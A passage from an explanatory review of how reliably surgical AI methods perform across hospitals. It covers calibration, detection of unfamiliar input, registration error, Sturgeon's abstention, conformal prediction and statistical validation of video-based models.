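Hospitals can also differ in how often the event of interest happens. *Optimizing Latent Graph Representations of Surgical Scenes for Zero-Shot Domain Transfer* (2024) compares gallbladder videos from Strasbourg and Sichuan that researchers labelled by the same protocol. In the training videos, the first condition of the critical view of safety, that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder, was met in 15.6% of the Strasbourg frames and 2.1% of the Sichuan frames.

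Such a difference can make a model's output much less reliable, even if the model works equally well on both kinds of frame. If it recognises 80% of the frames in which the condition holds and wrongly reports the condition in 10% of the others, about 60% of its "condition met" outputs would be correct in Strasbourg. In Sichuan only 15% would be, so a surgeon who relied on them there would usually be misled.

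Part of the drop in performance at a new hospital may come from differences between the experts who label the videos. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) reports that in the training videos of the challenge run by Alapatt and colleagues, at least one of three raters accepted the critical view in 27% of the videos that counted as insufficient. A different panel of raters could therefore change a model's score even if the model stayed the same.

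### General-purpose models and unfamiliar surgery

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers train these models on very broad data, so their performance might depend less on the hospital than a specialist model's does. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Artificial Intelligence* (Rau, Endo and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 such models on 38 combinations of task and dataset.

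Much of the specialist model's lead over general models depended on being tested on data like its training data. On one such set of gallbladder videos, a specialist model had an F1 score of 0.62 for naming instruments, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o, the best general model. But when Rau and colleagues used an instrument model trained on a different dataset, it scored below GPT-4o, which had no training for the task. This does not make general models safe to use, since GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had F1 scores under 0.03 on several phases of gastric bypass.

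*How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, November 2026) describes a larger test of 17 models on seven procedures. The best model named the right phase in 24.8% of cases, while always naming the most common phase would have scored 29.9%. On the critical view of safety, several models scored 71.2% by always giving the most frequent grade, which is no better than chance after adjusting for how often each grade occurs. Others, including GPT-4o-mini, often reported conditions as met when the experts had given low grades, a dangerous error because it encourages the surgeon to cut. The only proprietary models tested were GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

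Training on surgical data improves these models considerably. In *Surg-R1*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on surgical images and 320,000 examples of written reasoning. It averaged 60.0% on six outside datasets from five institutions, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier surgical model. It identified the surgical phase correctly 80.9% of the time in gallbladder removal but only 49.9% of the time in gastric bypass, although its training data covered both operations.

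Two details make the outside test weaker than it appears. One of the five institutions, the University Hospital of Strasbourg, also supplied half of the gastric bypass videos in a dataset used for training, so its test videos showed new patients from a hospital already represented in training. The model also judged the critical view with 92.5% accuracy at West China Hospital, the source of the Sichuan videos above. In those videos, always answering "not met" would have been correct in 85–98% of frames, depending on the condition. If the new test frames were similar, that accuracy would not be impressive.

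A model's answers may depend less on the image than they should. *SurgCheck* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one general model fell from 28.1% to 24.6% when researchers reworded questions to remove clues to the answer. Such clues remain when a model is tested at a new hospital, so they can hide a drop in its ability to interpret the images there.

### How much the remedies recover

The cheapest remedy is to disturb the training images on purpose. Developers routinely vary colour, contrast and position, and they can also paint in artificial smoke or blood. Ding and colleagues measured what each step added for UNet++:

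| Training | Blood | Smoke | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 0.691 | 0.678 | 0.525 |
| General variation | 0.931 | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| General variation plus simulated smoke, blood and darkness | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.850 |

General variation in the training images improved robustness the most, and simulation helped most with smoke. The two best teams scored above 0.90 in all three conditions without access to the challenge's own degraded images, although one built its smoke simulator using real images of surgical smoke from another collection. However, both teams knew in advance which conditions to expect, and surgeons encounter disturbances that no developer thought to simulate. Simulation can also fail to prepare a model for the condition it imitates. One team darkened its training images, but its score still fell from 0.940 on clean images to 0.537 in low light.

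Real examples of smoke and blood are more dependable than simulated ones but cost more to collect and label. To recover the performance lost to smoke, the organisers needed smoky images equal to about 20% of the clean training set, and for blood they needed about 80%. When they repeated the comparison on real gallbladder videos that already contained smoke and blood, adding simulated versions made little difference.

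Training on several hospitals deals with site differences more directly. In the gastric bypass experiment, it recovered almost all of the lost performance. But the combined model had twice as many training videos, and Lavanchy and colleagues tested it only at the two hospitals that had supplied them. Performance might still drop sharply at a third hospital. Alapatt and colleagues report that the challenge on the critical view of safety drew on 54 institutions and that the largest gain in robustness was 17%, the same as the gain in overall performance.

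Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their videos. In federated training, each hospital trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the updated model values. *Spatio-Temporal Representation Decoupling and Enhancement for Federated Instrument Segmentation in Surgical Videos* (2025) found that federated training worked better than training at each site alone, and treated training on pooled data as the upper limit. It also tested the model on lung surgery from a site outside the federation, which is the more relevant test for a hospital buying a finished product. A federated model still can't learn from difficult cases that none of the participating hospitals recorded.

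Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before the surgical task. Removing it lowered UNet++'s score from 0.931 to 0.813 on images with blood and from 0.782 to 0.614 on images in low light. Making the model larger barely helped. Pretraining on video may also help with new procedures. In *Large-scale Self-supervised Video Foundation Model for Intelligent Surgery* (2025), models pretrained on everyday video beat those pretrained on still images by an average of 10.8% at recognising the phases of cataract surgery.

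Further training on surgical data can help or harm. *SurgSLOT* (2025) reports that SAM 2 scored 64.2 out of 100 at following structures through surgical videos, and 81.0 after further training on a broad surgical collection. A version adapted to general medical images scored 42.5. Ding and colleagues found that a surgical version of SAM 2 did worse than the original on their clean images (0.812 against 0.891), probably because its surgical training images looked too different from theirs.

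A hospital can also adapt a finished model to its own patients and equipment. *Leveraging generic foundation models for multimodal surgical data analysis* (2025) found that further training on unlabelled surgical videos improved a general video model. Rau and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and put up to five labelled examples per class into the prompt. This more than tripled the F1 scores of GPT-4o and Gemini on the critical view of safety, but cut their scores for locating instruments to nearly zero.

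Adaptation creates a new version of the method, so the hospital needs fresh test cases to find out whether it works. Adaptation also does little for rare anatomy. If 2% of patients have a variant, a hospital that adapts a model on 50 of its own videos can expect one such patient, and has a 36% chance of having none. When a patient has the variant, a method that detects the unfamiliar input and withholds its output serves the team better.

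## How a method can signal that its output should not be trusted

A method can withhold doubtful outputs only if it computes a number that tracks its chance of being wrong. This could be the model's confidence, a measure of how unfamiliar the input looks or, in navigation, how closely the scan fits the patient. Any of these numbers can look reassuring even when the output is wrong.

### Calibration

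A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that outputs with 90% confidence are correct nine times in ten. To check this, testers group the outputs by confidence and count how many in each group are correct. Suppose that a model names one duct in each of 1,000 test operations:

| Average stated confidence | Outputs | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
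| 55% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 10 points |
| 95% | 700 | 616 | 88% | 7 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b and n is the total. The table gives 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points.

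A surgeon is most likely to act on the outputs in the bottom row, where the model errs in 12% of cases instead of the stated 5%. Even perfectly calibrated 95% confidence would be too low for a cut that is worth making only when the chance of error is below 1%.

A low ECE does not make a model useful either. The model in the table is right 796 times in 1,000. If it gave every output a confidence of 79.6%, its ECE would be zero, but the surgeon could not use that confidence to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

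Developers often correct overconfidence by temperature scaling. They divide the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, before converting the scores to probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but not its highest-scoring answer. The correction is fitted to the conditions in the held-out data, so it can fail when there is smoke or when the model is used at a new hospital.

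### Detecting unfamiliar input

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenMIBOOD* that a model can be more confident about surgical video frames unlike those it was trained on than about familiar ones. They trained a model to name instruments in smoke-free frames of gallbladder removals from one hospital. They then tested 24 detectors of unfamiliar images on smoky frames from the same hospital, on other operations with different instruments, and on unrelated procedures such as cataract surgery. The table shows how often three of the detectors rated a random unfamiliar frame as stranger than a random familiar one; guessing would score 50%.

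| Detector | Smoke | Other instruments | Unrelated procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 32% | 50% | 33% |
| ViM | 72% | 81% | 55% |
| MDSEns | 65% | 97% | 99% |

The model's confidence was worse than guessing at identifying smoky frames because the model was usually more confident about them. When it labelled an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames of robotic instruments that were not in its training data.

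MDSEns, the best detector overall, measures how far an image lies from the training data at several stages of the model's processing. It responds strongly to general appearance, such as colour and edges. In a parallel test on microscope slides, it easily detected slides from another scanner and another species, but had difficulty detecting a new cell type from the familiar scanner. Such a detector might therefore flag images from a new camera in the operating room but miss a rare duct filmed with the usual one.

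A model can also be right about an unfamiliar image. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) compared uncertainty measures on fetal ultrasound images. Models trained to recognise the scanner were better at spotting unfamiliar images. But when a second model skipped images based on these models' uncertainty, its remaining answers were less accurate than when it used uncertainty from its own task. Developers therefore need to test whether a detector catches both errors and unfamiliar images.

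False alarms accumulate when a method checks its input repeatedly. The experimental robot in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) measures how widely its predictions for the next movement vary. Before each movement it runs a statistical test at the 5% level and returns control to the surgeon if the situation looks unfamiliar. If 5% of ordinary checks raised a false alarm and the checks were independent, a stitch with 20 checks would have a 64% chance of at least one interruption. Successive checks are correlated, so the real figure would probably be lower.

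### A reassuring number in navigation

To align a scan with the patient, a surgeon can touch several markers on the patient with a tracked pointer. Software then finds the position and rotation that best match these points to the same markers on the scan. Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the misfit that remains at the markers. The surgeon cares about the target registration error (TRE), the misfit at the point of surgery, but there is usually no marker there with which to measure it.

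Fitzpatrick and colleagues derived approximate formulas for both, which *Fiducial detection and registration for 3D IMRT QA with organ‐specific dose information* applies in radiotherapy. They start from the fiducial localization error (FLE), the typical error in locating one marker:

FRE² ≈ ((N − 2) / N) × FLE²

TRE² ≈ (FLE² / N) × (1 + ⅓ × (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²))

N is the number of markers. The three terms refer to three perpendicular axes through the centre of the marker arrangement. For each axis, d is the target's distance from it and f is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the markers from it.

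Suppose that there are four markers, that FLE is 2 mm and that f is 30 mm for every axis. The expected FRE is then 1.4 mm. At the centre of the markers, every d is zero and the expected TRE is 1.0 mm. For a target 120 mm from the centre along one of the axes, the three distances are 0, 120 and 120 mm, so

TRE² ≈ (4 / 4) × (1 + ⅓ × (0 + 16 + 16)) ≈ 11.7

and TRE is about 3.4 mm. The expected FRE is the same for both targets. Placing the markers twice as far apart would reduce the error at the distant target to 1.9 mm, and the expected FRE would still be 1.4 mm.

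These formulas describe averages over many registrations. In a single patient, FRE can be even more misleading because it does not include error that all the markers share. If the skin carrying all four markers slips 3 mm sideways after the scan, the software shifts the scan by 3 mm to match. FRE is then zero, but the error is 3 mm everywhere in the bone.

Fiducial registration error (FRE) measures the marker error that remains after the fit, while target registration error (TRE) comes from the marker error that shifted the fit. When marker errors are random, independent and of similar size, these two parts are almost statistically independent, as in any least-squares fit. Among patients with the same marker layout, a lower FRE therefore does not predict a lower TRE. A very high FRE is still a useful warning because it may mean that a marker has moved or that the software has matched the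 wrong pair.

It is better to measure the error at points that were not used in the fit. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, on spinal navigation, used five markers for registration and three separate points to measure target registration error. A surgeon can do something similar by touching a bony landmark with the pointer and checking where the pointer appears on the scan.

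The display in *Visual display for surgical targeting* draws an ellipse at the instrument tip that should contain the true position 95% of the time. The ellipse shows the surgeon where accuracy is worse, but it depends on an assumed marker error and would not grow if the skin had slipped.

### How Sturgeon withholds a diagnosis

Abstention lowers the error rate among the answers a method gives, but also lowers coverage, the share of cases that get an answer. *Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery* (Vermeulen, Pagès-Gallego and colleagues, 2023) reports both for Sturgeon, a program that identifies the type of a brain tumour during the operation. The type affects how much the surgeon should remove, because complete removal improves survival for some tumours but, for others, brings little benefit and risks damaging the brain.

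Sturgeon uses DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that differs between tumour types. In the time available, a portable sequencer can read only 0.5–4% of the sites in the reference data, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. Its developers therefore simulated 36.8 million incomplete readings from 2,801 reference profiles and trained four neural networks on them to distinguish 91 classes of tumour and normal tissue.

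Temperature scaling reduced the individual networks' expected calibration error from 0.025 to 0.002 on simulated test data. In use, however, Sturgeon reports its most confident network's answer, which tends to raise the stated confidence. The team chose a cautious confidence cut-off of 0.95, below which Sturgeon gives no diagnosis.

In data from another research group, Sturgeon was wrong in 32 of 415 sequencing runs (7.7%) without the cut-off. With it, Sturgeon returned a result for 260 runs, and eight of those results were wrong (3.1%). This is within the 5% error rate that a calibrated score of at least 0.95 would allow. Four of the eight errors came from a single tumour sample.

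When a method is already accurate, raising its confidence cut-off removes many more correct diagnoses than wrong ones. In simulations based on 68 children's tumours, with 25 minutes of sequencing, Sturgeon gave 95.3% correct and 2.0% wrong diagnoses at a cut-off of 0.8. At 0.95, it gave 86.2% correct and 0.5% wrong, losing about six correct diagnoses for every error it avoided.

Vermeulen and colleagues then ran Sturgeon during 25 operations at two Dutch hospitals and had results less than 90 minutes after the tissue was taken. It gave 18 correct diagnoses, withheld seven and made no confident errors. Of the seven withheld cases, four had too little tumour in the sample, one was a type missing from the reference data and two were unusual tumours. These are good reasons to withhold a diagnosis, but 18 diagnoses are too few to show that confident errors are rare.

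Later reports are encouraging but less detailed. *Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery*, a talk abstract on the website of the sequencer maker Oxford Nanopore, describes more than 50 live cases. Most received an accurate diagnosis, and almost all the others fell below the cut-off. The summary of *How ‘Sturgeon’ guides the surgeon in pediatric neuro-oncology*, by Sie, Eelkman Rooda and colleagues, reports that Sturgeon usually supported the planned approach and sometimes changed it. Its use was also associated with fewer repeat operations, though this does not show that Sturgeon prevented them.

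*ROBIN* describes another sequencing method, which researchers ran on 50 tumours during surgery. After 24 hours of sequencing, too late for the operation, it had classified 45 correctly. The errors came from tumour types missing from the training data and from too little tumour DNA, which are similar to the causes of Sturgeon's withheld cases.

It is also unclear how often such results change what surgeons do. *Intraoperative DNA methylation classification of brain tumors impacts neurosurgical strategy*, which tested a forerunner of Sturgeon, concluded that the result would have supported a different strategy in 12 of 20 patients. Eelkman Rooda, Sie and colleagues (2026), in *The emerging role of intraoperative nanopore sequencing on the neurosurgical strategy*, estimate that the strategy changes in about 10–20% of operations. They work at one of the first hospitals to use Sturgeon, and warn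 that hospitals are adopting the technique faster than researchers are producing strong evidence about its effect on patients.

### Split conformal prediction

The team behind Sturgeon chose 0.95 by judgement. Split conformal prediction calculates a cut-off from data and comes with a mathematical guarantee. It works with almost any model. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) uses it to draw regions that should contain an anatomical landmark, and *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) applies it to the future path of an instrument. When a model chooses between named structures, the method returns a set of possible answers. In a hypothetical example, the procedure is as follows:

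1. Developers set aside operations that they did not use for training, called the calibration set. Here there are nine, each with one structure that experts have named.
2. For each operation, they calculate a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct structure. In order, the nine scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.41, 0.66 and 0.85.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate α, here 20%, and take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With n = 9 this is the eighth score, 0.66.
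4. For a new patient, the method keeps every structure that would score 0.66 or less, which means every structure with a probability of at least 0.34.

If the model assigns a probability of 55% to the cystic duct, 40% to the main bile duct and 5% to an artery, the prediction set contains both ducts, and the surgeon should look again before cutting. If the model assigns 93% to the cystic duct, the set contains only that structure.

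The set is guaranteed to contain the correct structure with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 80%, if the new operation comes from the same source as the other nine. The new operation's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, and in eight of them the correct structure stays in the set. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets.

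Stricter guarantees require more calibration operations, with at least 99 for a guarantee of 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by including every structure. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn, so the true success rate of a particular cut-off varies. With nine calibration operations, it varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

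### Where the guarantee fails

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the new case could swap places with any calibration case without changing the probabilities. Frames from the same operation do not meet this condition when the new case comes from a different patient. A thousand frames from each of nine operations still come from only nine patients, so treating them as 9,000 cases would make the calculation far too optimistic. *When accuracy hides risk* avoided this by treating the last 90 seconds before the first clip as one case. The study's software confirms the critical view of safety if the model's score stays above the cut-off for three seconds.

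A new hospital also breaks exchangeability. Even in that study, which split one international collection into development and test videos, 29% of the development videos met the standard for the critical view, compared with 21% of the test videos. The researchers acknowledge that their system, as deployed, has no exact guarantee.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average. The researchers set the cut-off so that the software would wrongly confirm at most 10% of inadequate views. On the 300 test videos, it wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 inadequate views (10.5%), close to the target. But among the 39 inadequate views that one of the three experts accepted, it wrongly confirmed eight (21%). In five of those eight, most of the experts did not see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder, the criterion most directly connected with cutting the wrong duct.

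A better model can make more errors on disputed videos and still meet the same overall error limit. If disputed videos make up 27% of inadequate views and the overall limit is 10%, halving the error rate on clear videos from 6% to 3% allows the rate on disputed videos to rise from 21% to 29%. The paper also proves a version of this result under simplifying assumptions. Across 11 models, the more accurate ones tended to make more errors on disputed videos, but the trend was statistically uncertain.

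The proposed remedy is a stricter cut-off that must meet the limit separately for disputed videos and for large groups of countries and equipment makers. It reduced wrong confirmations of disputed videos from eight to two, but it also reduced the share of adequate views that the software confirmed at the right time from 35% to 10%. About half of all confirmations were wrong under either cut-off, because most of the videos showed inadequate views.

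To certify an error limit of 10% for a patient group with 90% confidence, developers need at least 22 calibration cases from that group. For a limit of 1%, they need at least 230. If 2% of patients have a particular duct variant, developers would have to collect about 1,100 operations to get 22 cases with that variant, and about 11,500 to get 230.

### When the surgeon cannot wait

When a method abstains, the surgeon still has to decide. Abstention therefore reduces harm only if the surgeon does better without the output than with it. Suppose that a method answers in 80% of cases and errs in 1% of those, but would err in 20% of the remaining, harder cases. If it always answered and the surgeon always followed it, the overall error rate would be 4.8%. If it abstained in the hard cases and a surgeon with time to dissect further erred in 10% of them, the overall rate would fall to 2.8%. During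 heavy bleeding, the surgeon might err in 30% of the hard cases, and the overall rate would be 6.8%, which is worse than if the method had always answered.

Brain tumour surgery can often continue during the delay. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues report that neurosurgeons rarely stop to wait for a diagnosis. Surgeons send tissue as soon as they expose the tumour and keep removing the tumour during the analysis, so that the result arrives before they reach the areas where damage would be most serious. If Sturgeon then withholds its result, the team still has the pathologist's frozen section.

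When a method abstains, the reason determines whether waiting longer will help. *Brain tumor classification from FFPE samples using nanopore methylation sequencing* treats Sturgeon scores between 0.80 and 0.95 as a likely diagnosis that further sequencing might settle. In the simulations of samples with too little tumour, more sequencing barely helped, so it would be better for the surgeon to send another piece of tissue. A display that showed only "no result" would not help the team choose between sequencing for longer and sending more tissue.

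Vermeulen and colleagues suggest that a cut-off below 0.95 may be acceptable when a pathologist weighs the result against other evidence. This is reasonable if the pathologist forms an opinion before seeing Sturgeon's result, because otherwise a wrong result could influence the opinion used to check it.

A method that abstains too often gives the surgeon little information. On the 300 gallbladder videos, the stricter cut-off produced only 15 confirmations, so the software would have prompted the surgeon to look again in 95% of operations. The view was inadequate in 79% of all videos and in 81% of those with a prompt, so a prompt would have revealed almost nothing about that patient.

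## How to measure performance on surgical video

A team can change a model's score without changing the model, by dividing the videos differently, choosing another metric or averaging in another way. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 pitfalls that can make such scores misleading, and ways to avoid them. A group of 92 experts, mostly engineers and surgeons, agreed on the list through a Delphi process, in which they answered questionnaires individually and then revised the results over six rounds. The pitfalls concern the data, the choice of metric, and how researchers aggregate and report the results.

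### Data: the same patient in training and test sets

Much of the evidence uses the Dice coefficient, which compares the pixels that a model marks with those that experts marked:

Dice = 2 × shared pixels / (pixels marked by the model + pixels marked by the experts)

If the experts mark 1,000 pixels and the model marks 900, with 760 marked by both, the Dice score is (2 × 760)/(1,000 + 900), or 0.80. For a single outline, Dice is the same as the F1 score.

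Data leakage, a common pitfall, occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during development. It happens easily with video because one operation yields thousands of frames and neighbouring frames are almost identical. Reinke and colleagues trained a standard model to outline instruments in bowel surgery. When they divided the frames at random, so that every patient appeared in both the training and the test data, the Dice score was 0.74. On patients who were not in the training data, it was 0.55. Surgeons always use the software on new patients, so only the lower figure is relevant.

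### Metrics: predictions that flicker

Most metrics score each frame separately and ignore the order of the frames. Suppose a model names the current phase once a second during a ten-minute phase, and 30 of its 600 outputs are wrong. Its accuracy is 95% whether those errors form one mistake lasting half a minute or 30 separate flashes of the wrong phase, which would change the displayed label 60 times. A display that flickered like that would be close to useless in an operating room.

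Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Temporal Inference Dynamics for Online Surgical Phase Recognition*, measured how much flicker in a model's predictions accuracy scores can miss. They added a rule to existing models that lets the predicted phase change only after evidence for the new phase has built up over successive frames. On the Cholec80 gallbladder videos, the rule raised one model's accuracy only from 88.6% to 89.1%, but raised its Edit score from 12.5 to 51.5.

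To calculate the Edit score, testers reduce the model's output to a list of phases in order and compare it with the experts' list:

Edit = 100 × (1 − e/n)

Here e is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, and n is the length of the longer list. If an operation has seven phases and the model splits it into 56 segments that include those seven in the correct order, e is 49 and the score is 12.5.

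The Edit score ignores how long each segment lasts, so very different predictions can get the same score. In an example from the paper, the true labels of 12 frames are AAAAABBBBCCC. A model that always answers A is right in five frames. A model that answers CABCBBAACAAB is right in two and changes its label eight times, yet both have an Edit score of 33.3. The paper's alternative, the temporal fragmentation index, is the sum of the shares of wrong frames in each unbroken run of one predicted label, divided by the number of true segments. Lower is better, and the first model scores about 0.2 while the second scores 2.5.

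A stricter rule for changing phase makes the output steadier, but it can also make the software recognise a real change late or miss it, so testers should report the delay as well. Some smoothing methods avoid this problem only because they run on recordings. Athreya, Melehy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry*, divided the camera's view into 28 sectors and labelled the tissue in each as the surgeon pushed a tube through the abdominal wall. Smoothing cut the label changes from 66.2 to 19.5 per sector per minute and raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.6%, but it used later frames to correct earlier ones, which is impossible during an operation.

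Dice can also miss errors within a single frame that matter to a surgeon. Reinke and colleagues show two outlines of a gallbladder that both have a Dice score of 0.82, although one follows the organ's edge and the other is badly misshapen. Normalised surface distance, which measures how closely an outline matches the organ's edge, gives them different scores. Neither measure gives extra weight to the part of the edge where the surgeon will cut.

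### Aggregation: one number for a whole operation

An average over all frames gives long, easy phases the most weight. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows*, trained separate models in London, Milan and Beijing to recognise the phases of robot-assisted prostate removal. On nine London recordings, the Beijing model labelled 62.7% of frames correctly. It recognised 97% of the frames in which the surgeon was freeing the bladder, but only 13% of those in which the surgeon was separating the back of the bladder neck. This latter step took an average of 15.9 minutes, and the model assigned 2.1 minutes to it. The overall figure does not show that the model missed most of one step and over-reported another.

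### What published studies report

Reinke and colleagues then checked how common such problems are. They reviewed all 46 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference that applied deep learning to surgery. MICCAI is the leading meeting on computing for medical images and interventions. Two people screened each paper, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. In 2026 the team added a simpler screening of 89 papers from the 2025 meeting.

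| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of test videos | 22 | 10 |
| Did not assess properties specific to video over time | 77% | 72% |
| Used a temporal metric | 1 paper | 7 papers |
| Reported confidence intervals | 1 paper | 1 paper |
| Allowed for related frames, among studies that had them | 5% | 1% |
| Stated that the test set was untouched during development | 47% | 22% |

A confidence interval is a range of true performance values compatible with the test data. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead over another method is real. The 77% figure refers to the 35 papers to which the question applied.

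The team found no systematic improvement. The share of papers using temporal metrics rose from 2% to 8%, but the test sets became smaller. One person did the 2025 screening alone, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The share of papers with a clearly untouched test set fell by more than that, but the drop mostly reflects unclear reporting. Papers that didn't make clear whether the test set was untouched rose from 37% to 74%, and some of those teams may have kept their test data separate without mentioning it.

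*Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding* (2025), a review of 188 studies, gives little evidence that journal papers measure performance better than conference papers, which often present early ideas. About 71% of the studies relied on small datasets from a single centre, 10% used external data, and 38% estimated how much the model's performance varied.

### How much information the frames carry

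Papers with few test videos often report thousands of test frames. RobustMIS, a 2019 competition in outlining surgical instruments, had a final test set of 2,231 frames from only ten operations. Frames from one operation share a patient, a surgeon and a camera, so a model that does well on one frame will probably do well on the others.

The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise average. If n scores are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If the frames instead come in groups of m per video, and r is the correlation between two scores from the same video, each frame also shares a covariance of rσ² with m − 1 others. The variance of the average then becomes

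(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

and the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

RobustMIS has about 223 frames per video. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same video, the number of frames must be divided by 1 + 222 × 0.5 = 112 to get the effective sample size, so 2,231 frames carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. A confidence interval that treated the frames as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √112, or about 10.6.

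Labelling twice as many frames from the same ten operations would still give the equivalent of only about 20 independent frames, whereas doubling the number of operations would give about 40.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

In practice, nobody knows r beforehand. The bootstrap avoids the need to assume a value. It estimates how much a score would vary between test sets by drawing many new test sets from the existing one. The ordinary version draws single frames, which treats them as independent. Reinke and colleagues compared it with a hierarchical version, which Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, had studied for measurements that are grouped in a similar way. For RobustMIS, it works as follows:

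1. Draw ten operations at random from the ten in the test set, putting each back after drawing it. Some operations will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn operation, draw frames at random in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score over all the drawn frames.
4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

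Resampling whole operations instead of single frames changes the estimated uncertainty. Suppose that there are only three operations, with an equal number of frames and average Dice scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. Drawing single frames takes about a third from each operation, so the average stays close to 0.85. When whole operations are drawn, the worst one is absent about 30% of the time and fills all three places about 4% of the time. The average therefore ranges from about 0.70 to 0.95, which better reflects the uncertainty of a result based on three patients.

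For the ten RobustMIS algorithms, the hierarchical intervals were typically 2.3 times as wide as the ordinary ones for Dice and 2.1 times as wide for the boundary measure.

The effect was much larger in CholecTriplet, a competition based on 45 videos of gallbladder surgery. Its models have to name each action as a combination of instrument, verb and target, such as a grasper pulling back the gallbladder. The main measure is mean average precision. To calculate it, testers take each of the 100 actions and rank the frames by the model's confidence that the action is taking place. At each frame that shows the action, they calculate the share of frames up to that rank that also show it, and then they average these shares. If only the frames ranked first and third show the action, its average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. The mean over all actions gives a rare action as much weight as a common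 one.

Hierarchical intervals were 13.3 times as wide for mean average precision, 10.9 times as wide when common actions counted for more in that average, and 7.2 times as wide for top-5 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right answer is among the model's top five predictions.

These results allow a rough check on the assumed correlation (r) of 0.5. Widening by a factor of 2.3 for Dice corresponds to an r of about 0.02, which would make the 2,231 frames equivalent to about 420 independent ones instead of 20. For top-5 accuracy, with about 88 frames per video, the same calculation gives an r of about 0.6. The figure of 20 is therefore too low for outlining instruments but about right for a task like naming actions.

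With 88 frames per video, even perfectly correlated frames would widen an interval by a factor of at most √88, or 9.4, so the formula cannot explain the factor of 13.3. But mean average precision is not a simple average over frames, and the team calculated it per video in the hierarchical version. Many actions occur only a few times in a single video, which probably made the scores less stable. Part of the widening may therefore come from the metric rather than from dependence between frames.

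Wider intervals are better only if they contain the true value as often as they should. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) tested this by simulation for AI agents that operate computers, where the data also have several levels. Resampling only the lowest level produced intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time, when they were meant to contain it 95% of the time. Resampling one more level raised this to 56%, and resampling all of them raised it to 95%. The percentages will differ for surgical data, but the reason for the failure is the same.

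Surgical data is grouped by hospital as well as by patient, because operations at one hospital share surgeons and equipment. A team that wants to make claims about new hospitals therefore has to resample hospitals too, and needs enough of them to do so. The ten RobustMIS operations come from a collection recorded in Heidelberg, so a confidence interval based on them accounts for variation among similar patients, but not for the drop in performance that can follow a move to another hospital.

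Even with a correct method, intervals can be unreliable when there are very few operations. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested interval methods on 24 imaging tasks and found that reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and the task. Liu, Shi and colleagues followed good practice by resampling whole recordings. Their Beijing model was right in 89.4% of frames from seven local recordings, with an interval from 78.3% to 95.6%. They call such intervals descriptive, which is sensible with so few recordings.

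### What averages and rankings can hide

Reinke and colleagues also split the RobustMIS results by what was visible in the frame, using seven algorithms that outline each instrument separately. In the 260 frames where instruments crossed, the median Dice was 0.34 lower than in the full test set, and for one algorithm 0.52 lower. Smoke and fast movement caused smaller drops.

Instruments routinely cross during surgery, so a robot that relied on these outlines to keep its tools apart would often face its worst case. The comparison is less informative for conditions that are nearly always present. Reflections appeared in 2,190 of the 2,231 frames, so the score for frames with reflections had to be close to the overall score, however much reflections reduced performance.

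How researchers average scores across frames can even change which algorithm wins. The team ranked ten RobustMIS algorithms by near-worst performance, the score that only 5% of frames fall below, then repeated the ranking with five other ways of combining the frames, such as giving each operation or each phase equal weight. The original winner lost first place in four of the five new rankings and tied for it in the fifth. Most algorithms moved by only one place and the leading ones had similar scores, so the changes partly reflect the lack of a clear winner. A hospital that chose a product by its rank would still be relying on the averaging method, which many papers do not describe.

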